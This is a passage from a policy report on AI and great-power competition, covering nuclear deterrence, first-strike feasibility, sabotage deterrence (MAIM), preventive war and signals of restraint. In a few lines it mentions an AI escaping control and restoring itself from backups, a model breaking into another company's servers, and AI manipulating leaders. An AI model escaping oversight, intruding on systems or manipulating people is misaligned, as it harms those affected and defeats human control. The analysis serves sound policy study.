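Aschenbrenner had suggested a similar bargain. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits, and China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous AI. He thought any earlier treaty would fail, because either side could cheat and win within months. He wanted the United States to have a lead of about two years, because a country only two months ahead would have no time to slow down if its AI looked unsafe.

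The main objection from excluded countries is that they would have to accept lasting military inferiority in exchange for a promise. The coalition would have good reason to make generous offers while its rivals could still resist, but much less reason to honor them afterwards. China had already rejected such a coalition a year before Amodei's essay, when its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. The phrase "eternal 1991" would not help, because China's Communist Party studies the Soviet Union's collapse that year as a disaster to avoid.

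A rival that had lost would have little choice but to take the offer. Before then, it could still catch up or sabotage the leader, and announcing the plan would give it a reason to try. Sharing the benefits could also shorten the coalition's lead. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, the United States supplied heavy water for it, and India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. AI that helped a poor country run its factories might also help it design weapons, unless the coalition kept control of the AI. Many countries would resent that dependence on a foreign supplier.

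### Wonder weapons and systemic shifts

Dominance is only part of what worries RAND's analysts. In March 2025 Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI raised five hard problems for national security. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) lists them:

- wonder weapons
- systemic shifts in power
- non-experts who gain the ability to develop weapons of mass destruction
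- artificial entities with agency, meaning AI that acts on its own
- instability

A wonder weapon suddenly gives the first country to have it a decisive advantage. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre asked senators to imagine a company that could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the best 1 percent of humans, at the touch of a button. His example of a wonder weapon was a "splendid first cyber strike", which would exploit so many weaknesses in an enemy's defences that the enemy could not strike back in kind.

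A cyberattack is the most plausible form of sudden dominance, because software needs no factory and a country can copy it immediately. AI can already break into some real systems. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into another company's servers. Disabling a whole country's forces would be much harder, because the attacker would have to succeed almost everywhere at once, against networks it could not fully test beforehand. If it had a 95 percent chance of disabling each of 20 independent networks, its chance of disabling all of them would be only 36 percent. Its odds would be better if the networks shared a weakness or if the rival used the same software everywhere.

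Systemic shifts are gradual changes in what makes a country powerful. If AI made submarines much easier to find or replaced soldiers with cheap drones, states whose strength depends on submarines or large armies would lose influence. The economic route to dominance is also a systemic shift. According to an OpenAI paper on international security, general-purpose technology and long-run economic growth have often changed the balance of power more than specific weapons have. This suggests governments should worry about slow shifts at least as much as about powerful new weapons, even though a sudden attack is easier to imagine.

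The other three problems could arise without any country dominating. A terrorist might use AI to make a disease, an AI might escape control, or countries might go to war out of fear of what a rival was about to build. According to NSI, Mitre warned that progress on one problem may make another worse. For example, if a government kept its best AI secret, terrorists would have a harder time getting it, but rivals would have more reason to fear what the government was building.

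### From capability to power

CNAS assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, then examines how the United States or China would gain or lose power from it, since dominance would not follow automatically. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin also questions the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins permanently. He thinks Washington has based its strategy on that belief.

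Each of the five mechanisms CNAS proposes has limits. Faster economic growth could fund a state's other aims, but only as fast as the state can build factories and power stations. A state might gain influence over information by supplying the AI that people around the world ask for news and advice. But people can switch suppliers, and CNAS wants Washington to offer countries AI that is compatible with democracy and leaves them free to make their own choices. New military capabilities would give the most direct power, but they would have to get through testing and procurement first.

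The other two mechanisms could easily hurt the leader, so a state might build AGI first and end up weaker. Large-scale misalignment or loss of control would probably strike first in the country with the most capable AI. Downstream political effects include the effects on society of AI changing how people work. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion these effects and protect social cohesion, since a country dealing with unrest at home would have trouble using its advantage abroad.

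AGI might also fail the cost test that CNAS sets. If an AI analyst cost $200 an hour to run and was no better than a human paid $60 an hour, an intelligence agency would gain only where it had too few people or too little time. Prices would probably fall, but the best systems might remain expensive because every ministry and company would want them. Military gains would also depend on supplies, since an air force that has run out of missiles can do little with even a perfect plan for an air campaign.

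Adoption may take longer than the lead lasts. Sytsma notes that smartphones took four years to go from 10 to 50 percent of users, and armed forces often adopt technology more slowly than consumers. If the United States built a system seven months before China but needed five years to spread it through its forces, while China needed four, China would finish five months earlier.

RAND's *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) reported a consensus among the experts consulted that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI. But those experts thought China might do better at building existing AI into its weapons and workplaces. DeepSeek's success has made the first judgment look too confident, while the second has held up better. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that China's focus on adoption is working, with Chinese models ahead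 of American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Those downloads show that developers like free models, but such popularity is still far from military or economic power.

CNAS wants Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, and to rehearse when and how it might stop China from building it. The first recommendation makes sense only if a country that came second could still catch up. CNAS adds that AGI might not arrive at a clear moment or be visible to outsiders. The two governments might then not know who was ahead until one of them had turned its AI into something it could use.

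## 2025–2026: whether nuclear deterrence would survive

A state that had turned superhuman AI into better weapons and a far larger economy would still face rivals with nuclear missiles. Aschenbrenner expected such a state's advantage to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", a line that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes. Several specialists in nuclear strategy have since argued that he is probably wrong. Even *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which describes several ways to get around nuclear deterrence, calls undermining it "a high bar".

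A country has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. When two countries both have it, an attack by either would be suicidal, which strategists call mutual assured destruction. The number of weapons that would survive an attack matters more than the total, so countries hide, move or bury their weapons. The United States divides its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also keep missiles on lorries that can scatter along the roads.

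In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon explains why nuclear weapons are such an obstacle to dominance. Before they existed, a country's safety from invasion depended on the size of its army and economy. A country with nuclear missiles can hit an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 percent of America's, yet neither country can safely invade it. South Korea and the United States together are about 1,000 times as rich as North Korea, ten times the gap that Sytsma's simulations counted as extreme economic dominance, and they still cannot make it give up its nuclear weapons.

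Deterrence mainly protects what a country would risk nuclear war to keep. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because nobody would have believed a threat to start a nuclear war over it. They argue that if the United States lost the race to AGI, it could still defend its own territory but might be unable to resist Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The leader in AI might therefore win most wars fought in other countries but still be unable to dictate what a nuclear rival does within its own borders.

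### Finding every submarine

An attacker could remove a rival's second-strike capability by destroying the rival's weapons, cutting its leaders off from them, or shooting down whatever it fired in reply. Submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explained why in a March 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it, with some distortion. Modern nuclear submarines are also so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater.

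AI could help find submarines by combining many faint signals, such as sounds, the magnetic disturbance around a steel hull, and the slight wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), the AI policy researcher Pimpale describes a more detailed plan. Radar satellites would look for wakes, laser satellites would search the top 200 metres of the sea in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow whatever the satellites found. Pimpale thinks a country with a large lead in AI could afford this by the mid-2030s.

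The defender has some cheap countermeasures. It can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines close to home, where its sensors and ships protect them. Fearon relays a suggestion that submarines could hide in deep inland lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

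If AI made research ten times as fast, though, 20 years of progress would take two. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes this happening to undersea sensing by 2030. By 2040, science would have advanced by a century, and the last of the twelve planned US Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol. The paper presents this as an illustration rather than a forecast. The same kind of research could also make submarines quieter, and someone would still have to build the new sensors and deploy them across the oceans.

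An attacker would have to find every submarine. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed even one submarine could lose dozens of cities. The table shows the chance of finding them all if each search succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all 3 | Chance of finding all 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% |
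| 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% |

The attacker also has to sink what it finds. If it had a 95 percent chance of finding each of ten submarines and a 95 percent chance of sinking each one it found, it would destroy all ten only 36 percent of the time. The searches would not really be independent, which could help either side. A sensor good enough to expose one submarine would probably expose the others, but a decoy that fooled the sensor once might fool it every time.

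Most nuclear powers keep only a few missile submarines at sea in peacetime, and the United States normally has eight or nine. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an earlier and longer version of his case, Pimpale argues that a surprise attack would be easiest in peacetime because most of the enemy's submarines would be in port, its bombers on their airfields and its mobile launchers in their garages. In a crisis, the enemy would scatter them, making the attack much harder.

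The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. It came fairly close to tracking them well enough for a disarming strike, though Winter-Levy says it never did. The episode also shows that a defender can be slow to notice its own weakness.

### Mobile launchers and silos

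Crews hide mobile launchers in tunnels and under bridges or netting, and can move them at night or under cloud. Winter-Levy considers AI well suited to finding them. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training a model to recognise them.

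The attacker would not need a launcher's exact position, because it could bombard the whole area where the launcher might be, as most unclassified studies assume it would. That area grows with the time since the launcher was last seen. A launcher that could drive at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction might be anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometres after 30 minutes, roughly the flight time of a land-based missile between the United States and China. After ten minutes, about the flight time of a missile from a nearby submarine, the area would be about 310 square kilometres. Real launchers mostly keep to roads, so the true areas are smaller.

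The defender can also make its launchers harder to find and destroy without needing AI as good as the attacker's. If the launchers drive twice as fast, the attacker has to bombard four times the area. If the defender builds ten convincing dummies for every real launcher, the attacker has eleven times as many vehicles to watch.

Silos cannot move, but they are so strong that a warhead has to land almost on top of one to destroy it. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press described how the United States might attack all of Russia's fixed nuclear targets. According to Pimpale, they counted 799 aiming points and 2,890 warheads. That many warheads is nearly twice the 1,550 deployed warheads that the New START treaty allowed each country until it expired in February 2026. More accurate missiles would reduce the number needed, but China, with about 600 warheads in all, could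 not attempt anything similar against Russia.

Pimpale also expects better accuracy to weaken leaders' moral objections. If missiles could land within a few metres of a silo, much smaller warheads would destroy it, and he thinks deaths might fall from millions to tens of thousands. Even a leader who could accept that many deaths would still have to worry about the enemy's surviving weapons.

### Warning and command

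An attacker's warheads might hit some empty silos, because the United States, Russia and China can all use satellite and radar warning to fire back before the first explosion. Strategists call this launch on warning. It requires a country to detect the attack, report it to its leaders, decide what it means, send out orders and launch the missiles. An attacker only has to delay one of these steps long enough for its warheads to arrive before the missiles leave.

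A missile fired from a submarine near the coast can arrive in ten minutes or less. Lieber and Press thought that Russia's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand what was happening and respond. A cyberattack on the warning system might slow them down further. But Pimpale considers this the part of his plan that depends least on AI. Submarines could already approach an enemy's coast during the Cold War, so for AI to make a first strike possible, it will mainly have to solve the other problems.

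Pimpale and Winter-Levy largely agree that AI could greatly strengthen cyberattacks on nuclear command networks, but that an attacker would find it hard to be confident of success. The American network has more than 150 separate systems. Some nuclear command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit, and a government can keep its most important computers off any outside network. An attacker would probably need secret access for a long time, and a defender who discovered the intrusion might conclude that a nuclear attack was about to begin. For the same reason, the attacker could not safely test its malware on the real network.

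Killing a country's leaders or cutting their communications might not stop retaliation either. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if its leaders in Moscow were killed. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to retaliate automatically, but Pimpale says that it only passed the decision to officers in a bunker, because Soviet planners had judged full automation too dangerous. Fearon adds that disabled networks can recover, so a cyberattack would mainly give the attacker time to strike with other weapons.

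### Stopping the missiles that survive

An attacker with a good missile defence would not need to destroy every enemy warhead. If an attack destroyed 95 percent of an arsenal of 1,500 warheads, 75 would survive. The United States has only 44 interceptors to protect its territory from long-range missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of a hit, according to Pimpale's longer article. If it fired one at each of 44 warheads, it would stop about 24 on average, and about 51 of the 75 would get through.

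To have a better than 90 percent chance of stopping all 75 warheads, a defender would need nine interceptors for each, or 675. It would need nine more for each decoy that it could not tell from a real warhead. These figures assume that interceptors fail independently, but a design flaw could make many miss at once.

Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile while its engine was still burning, before it released its warheads and decoys. But they circle the Earth, so only a few are close enough to any one launch site at a time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on an online forum, says the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18. Pimpale suggests about 100,000 interceptors, which by the forum post's figure would be enough for about 60 such missiles launched together from the same area, and for fewer if the missiles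 burned out faster. That might be enough to destroy the missiles that survived a very successful first strike, but not those that survived a poor one.

Nuclear weapons can be delivered without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon suggests that a country worried about missile defence could hide small nuclear devices inside the attacker's territory in advance, much as traffickers smuggle in drugs. AI might help the attacker search for them, but the attacker would struggle to be sure it had found them all.

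### Whether AI could make defence cheaper than attack

Pimpale mainly argues that these tasks are currently too expensive, not physically impossible. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. The defender must therefore spend ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spends, a cost-exchange ratio of 10 to 1. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would need to spend only ten cents per dollar.

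He expects most of the saving to come from office work, and cites the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration, sales and similar costs make up 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent is spent on making and launching what they sell. If AI did all the research and administration at no cost, half to about two-thirds of the spending would disappear, so costs would fall by a factor of two to three.

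| Change in the leader's costs | Price of an interceptor | Spending needed to counter $1 of missiles |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $10 |
| Research and administration become free | $3 million to $5 million | $3 to $5 |
| Tenfold fall | $1 million | $1 |
| Hundredfold fall | $100,000 | $0.10 |

Pimpale predicts that the cost of military hardware could fall about tenfold. In his example, that would only bring the interceptor's cost down to the missile's. A $100,000 interceptor would require a hundredfold drop. Even if research and administration were free, production costs would have to fall by a factor of three to five for the tenfold drop and about 30 to 50 for the hundredfold drop.

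His partial answer is that component prices also include a lot of office work. A star tracker, the camera that tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, though its parts may be worth only a few thousand. A factory that made thousands of interceptors could also spread its fixed costs over more units. These savings might make a tenfold fall in cost possible. But some of the research budget pays for fuel, test sites and hardware, which would still cost money even with better thinking. Launch companies still developing new rockets also probably spend a larger share of their money on research than a company mass-producing an established missile.

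The ratio also depends on the other side's costs. If AI made the leader's interceptors ten times cheaper and the follower's missiles five times cheaper, an interceptor would cost $1 million and a missile $200,000. The leader would still have to spend five dollars for each of the follower's. Decoys could also offset the savings from cheaper interceptors. Even if an interceptor cost $100,000, stopping a $1 million missile accompanied by nine convincing decoys would cost $1 million.

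Pimpale's argument is therefore much stronger against Russia, which has no significant AI industry, than against China. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly predicts that China could probably use its own AI to preserve its deterrent, while Russia's deterrent would delay but not prevent economic decline and perhaps political collapse. The smaller nuclear powers would be in the most danger, because they have fewer warheads and depend more on other countries.

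The leader would also need its lead to last. Pimpale estimates that the leader would need two to five years to build the necessary weapons and satellites once its AI was far enough ahead. A follower that stayed seven months behind, China's recent average, would match that AI long before the leader finished building. Pimpale expects the gap to widen as AI takes over more AI research, so his case depends on the same feedback loop as most other forecasts of dominance.

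### How certain an attacker would have to be

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's strongest argument is that no leader could be sure a first strike would work. Nobody can rehearse destroying every enemy submarine, launcher and silo at once. Simulations would depend on guesses about the enemy's secrets, and the enemy would be trying to make those guesses wrong. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located all of China's nuclear weapons. Even a president who did might not be willing to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons on that basis.

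Fearon reaches the same conclusion for a more general reason. A first strike can happen only once, so an AI couldn't learn from daily results as it could when managing air traffic. He doesn't see how even superhuman AI could reliably estimate the chance that thousands of untested steps would all succeed. The RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks the calculations needed to combine all the sensor data may be beyond any computer, though Winter-Levy is less sure. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* explains that Geist also expects AI to be good at deception, which could make it a "fog of war machine" that helps deterrence hold.

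*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much an attacker would need to gain. If p is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if the attack fails, and I is the cost of attacking, the gain must be at least (I + (1 − p)D)/p. If I is negligible, a leader with a 60 percent chance of success would need a gain worth two-thirds of the damage. The required gain falls to a ninth of the damage at 90 percent and about a hundredth at 99 percent.

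The formula is less reassuring than it may look, because a leader who valued world domination more than several of his own cities could decide to attack even at quite poor odds. The formula also assumes that waiting is safe, but a leader who expected a rival to become dominant first would accept even worse odds, which is the usual reasoning behind a preventive attack. Winter-Levy replies that leaders know what a nuclear war would look like and have only a vague idea of what losing an AI race would mean, so they would probably fear the war more.

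Strategists also disagree about whether partial success would be worth much. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the interview, says that even a 95 percent effective strike would change little, because the surviving 5 percent could still do enormous harm. That is the dominant view among academics, but the US government has long favored damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is far better than losing 20. A country that could greatly reduce its losses might make more credible threats in a crisis, even if it would never launch a surprise attack. AI could therefore give a nuclear state some extra leverage without making a disarming strike possible.

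A leader in AI might also avoid provoking retaliation by demanding one small concession at a time, none of them worth a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* discusses this strategy but questions whether anyone could predict which demand would provoke retaliation. The strategy would be safer with AI that could manipulate the enemy's leaders. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to AI that can control minds, but suspects that nuclear weapons would then not be among our five biggest problems.

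These arguments are all weaker if AI improves suddenly. Winter-Levy says deterrence depends on whether rivals can adapt faster than AI produces a military advantage. Rivals would see a country filling the oceans with sensors or launching thousands of interceptors, and would have time to respond, but they might not notice if AI learned to find submarines in data the United States already collects. He still expects armed forces to need time for testing and reorganisation, but he and Lalwani want governments to prepare for a sudden jump even if it seems unlikely.

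Deterrence would also be less effective against an AI that had escaped human control. A commenter on the forum post points out that such an AI could restore itself from backups after a war, so it might accept losses that no government would.

### Fear of a first strike that may never be possible

A government that believes its deterrent is about to fail may act on that belief even if it is wrong. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends more on what leaders expect of AI than on what it can do. Leaders may have very little evidence on which to base those expectations. In 1949 American and British aircraft found evidence of the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and some senior American officials still refused to believe it. According to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*,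 nothing comparable is likely to reveal what a rival's AI can do.

The obvious response is to build more weapons. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia are already trying to upgrade their arsenals because they see gaps in their deterrence. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, roughly three times as many as in 2020. AI is unlikely to be the main cause of that growth, most of which came before governments took superhuman AI seriously. But fear of AI could give all three countries another reason to continue.

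Quicker nuclear responses are more dangerous. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that countries afraid of losing their weapons would move closer to hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous signs of an attack more seriously. Goldstein and Salib think some countries might let more people order a launch, or build systems that fire unless someone regularly tells them not to. Rendall and colleagues expect automated launch decisions to appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, though they allow that AI might decide more rationally than people. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) includes machine errors and the loss of human checks on escalation among the dangers researchers have identified.

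Each of these measures would make a disarming strike harder and an accidental war more likely. In 1980 President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken by a call warning that hundreds of missiles were heading for the United States. A minute before he planned to wake the president, he learned from a second call that it was a false alarm. If he had believed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy America's missiles on the ground, he would have had more reason to trust the first call and not wait for another.

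## 2025–2026: sabotage, preventive war, restraint and moratorium

A government that fears for its nuclear deterrent can build more weapons or prepare to launch them faster, but neither affects its rival's AI. It could instead sabotage the AI project or go to war to stop it. The leading country could try to convince others that it would not abuse its power. Both countries could also agree to stop developing the AI, if each trusted the other to keep the agreement.

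### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that the United States and China hold each other back with threats of sabotage. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the AI data company Scale AI.

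Hendrycks and colleagues consider a rival that is close to building superhuman AI. The rival could use the AI to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either way, other states have a reason to disable the project, and a government that expects them to do so has little reason to start one. The researchers think this already describes relations between the United States and China. They reject an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence partly because satellites could easily spot the site, and China would not wait for the project to succeed.

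For the threat to work, a state must be able to detect a dangerous project and stop it, and its rival must know in advance what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement, which he calls an intelligence recursion. If an AI worked 100 times as fast as a person, 10,000 copies of it could do the work of a million researchers. He expects a recursion to take months, which would give another state time to notice and interrupt it.

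To maintain the balance, Hendrycks and colleagues want an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres, similar to the superpowers' 1972 agreement to limit their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They doubt that fortification would work, since an underground centre would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars. They also want governments to put large data centres far from cities, to explain how they would escalate from spying to sabotage to force, and to allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a centre that only runs a chatbot. AI inspectors might one day examine a project's code and report only whether it broke the rules.

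It is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. In a reply to critics, one of the paper's authors said it was both. He argued that states can already spy on and disrupt any large AI project, and that they should keep this possible as technology changes. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, treats MAIM mainly as a forecast that frightened states will use force.

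### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

A country under nuclear attack can usually see the missiles coming, tell who fired them and be almost certain of hitting back. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that, by contrast, a state might not notice a rival's decisive advance in AI, might not know who had attacked it, and could not be confident that its own sabotage would succeed. Some of these points build on an earlier commentary by three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr.

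The threshold is a particular problem, as David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, explains in *Refining MAIM* (2025). If AI makes research twice as fast one year, three times as fast the next and five times the year after, no single increase seems to justify risking a war. A model built for ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research, and its developers can improve it further after training. They often cannot predict what it will be able to do, so a foreign government has even less chance of judging correctly. If the government waits until AI is doing all the research, it may have almost no time left to act.

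Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular because the threat is not credible until inspections let a state see what it is threatening to respond to. The state could instead threaten something else the rival values, but governments have good reason to resist such blackmail.

Abecassis also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project, because developers can start again from earlier versions of their models. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have. In war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams have often sabotaged each other, but he has yet to see this stop AI development. If both countries lost three months of every year to sabotage, superhuman AI that was four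 years away would arrive in five years and four months.

A delay could still matter if the lead was short. A country seven months ahead that lost eight months to sabotage would end up behind. But the leader could respond in kind, and a state that wanted to stop its rival for good would need to threaten much more than the AI project. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and then its threat of sabotage would not be credible.

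Hendrycks and Khoja answer some of these objections in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers. They expect intelligence agencies to understand the stakes, and say that even a country's allies would be gravely concerned if it let AI design its own successors, because a loss of control would threaten them too. That concern makes it more likely that someone would want to intervene, but it does not make the project easier to detect or stop.

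Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Both are easier to monitor than a model's abilities. But an earlier line would also block a lot of harmless and useful AI, and a government would find it harder to justify attacking a chip factory than a project that was plainly about to produce superhuman AI.

### Why a weakening state might go to war

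Large-scale sabotage could lead to war, and some states might choose war deliberately. In a preventive attack, a state strikes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites the political scientist Robert Powell, who showed that a shift in power can lead to war even when each side knows everything about the other's strength and aims. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whatever the outcome. Either could expect to gain 30 from war (half of 100, minus 20), so both should prefer a peaceful deal that gives each 50. But if one state will soon be certain to win, it will then have no reason to honour the deal. The other may decide to fight now for an expected 30, since it would otherwise end up with nothing.

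But a preventive attack makes sense only if the weakening state is fairly sure it will otherwise be dominated. Suppose it counts domination as a loss of 100, puts the chance of it at 10 percent, and could halve that chance by attacking. The attack would then avert an expected loss of only 5, and a war with a nuclear power would do far more harm than that. If the chance of domination were 90 percent, halving it would avert an expected loss of 45.

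Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND think a preventive attack over AI is unlikely. Rendall and colleagues, who draw on their work, give several reasons. Superhuman AI is still hypothetical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. Both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either starting a war over something that looks as harmless as training a model. Patell and Guest place Burdette and his co-authors at one extreme of the debate about how likely such a conflict is, and Hendrycks and colleagues at the other.

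History mostly supports the sceptics. After the Second World War the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States attacked neither country, and both built nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but none of these three countries had nuclear weapons.

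Even a nuclear-armed state is not completely safe from attack. The United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. Like Triolo, they worry that a crisis over Taiwan could more easily become a war if each side also feared losing the AI race. Secret cyberattacks could add to the danger, since a government might enter the crisis unaware that its rival had already compromised its forces.

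Karl Mueller, in a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways to prevent an attack on an AI project. A country can protect or hide the project so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals and reward them for leaving it alone. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to give up protection, because a fortified project looks like a bid for dominance. Retaliation is difficult if nobody can tell who was behind an attack, and the remaining option, reassurance, requires a rival to believe a promise.

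### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince China and other adversaries that it would not use overwhelming AI to threaten their survival. Under this approach, which they call restraint, the United States would still build the AI but would commit in advance not to use it that way.

They see two main obstacles to a promise of restraint. The power-shift problem is that a promise made today has to hold when the United States is far stronger. Other countries can now punish a broken promise with sanctions or lost trade, but a dominant country might not care. A fine that looks enormous today might be trivial to an economy that had grown a hundredfold. The type-shift problem is that intentions change. Voters can replace a restrained president in four years, and a leader who meant to be restrained may think differently once domination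 is easy.

Giving something up to back a promise can make it more believable. Scholars of international relations call this a costly signal, and there are four kinds.

| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Example | Why it may not reassure a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public vow that stakes its reputation | A dominant state may not need its reputation |
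| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops in a crisis | An aggressor would pay it too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a foreign base | An aggressor would pay it too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping its promise | A deposit in escrow | The deposit may be worth less than domination |

Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to a peaceful state and 100 to an aggressive one, because the aggressive state also expects to gain 90 by dominating its rivals later. If a signal of peaceful intent costs 8, both states will send it and the rival learns nothing. If it costs 20, only the aggressive state will send it. Sunk and instalment costs therefore cannot show that a state is peaceful. To show that, the state must stand to lose more than 90 if it breaks its promise not to dominate its rivals.

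An escrow deposit could in principle be that large. The United States would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its word. Patell and Guest consider this one of the more promising signals, but hardly any country has tried anything like it. Someone would also have to hold the deposit where a dominant United States could not take it back.

The other approach, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, is to make domination impossible. American AI might be unable to design a decisive weapon, or it might refuse to help anyone design one. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI refuse reliably. Even if American engineers managed it, China would have to be sure that every powerful American AI it knew about had the restriction, that nobody had since removed it, and that there were no secret AIs without it. Ruling out secret AIs might require China to track a large share of America's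 computers.

A guarantee would also have to cover what the AI invents. An AI might refuse to attack anyone but help design a sensor that finds submarines, which a navy could then use without the AI. Because AI helps build its successors, each generation would also have to refuse to build a successor that lacked the same restriction. If that worked, people might be unable to correct an AI whose goals turned out to be wrong.

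Reassurance may not have to be perfect, however. China might doubt that decisive dominance is possible, that the United States is on course for it, or that Washington would use it to threaten China's survival. If China put the chance of each at 60 percent, it would put the overall danger at about 22 percent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If American promises lowered only the third chance to 40 percent, the danger would fall to about 14 percent, which might be too low to justify starting a war. The promises would also have to hold only until China caught up.

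Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several modest steps. American companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and officials could repeat their assurances in regular talks. Private assurances are easy to give, so they prove little, but regular talks would show whether American aims were changing. Companies would have to be part of any such promise, because Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, which a Google subsidiary built, as a sign of American state power.

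Aschenbrenner and Amodei wanted a clear leader to offer generous terms. On this analysis, that would be the worst time to offer them. Restraint would be more believable if it began while China could still punish the United States for breaking its word.

### The dangers of racing

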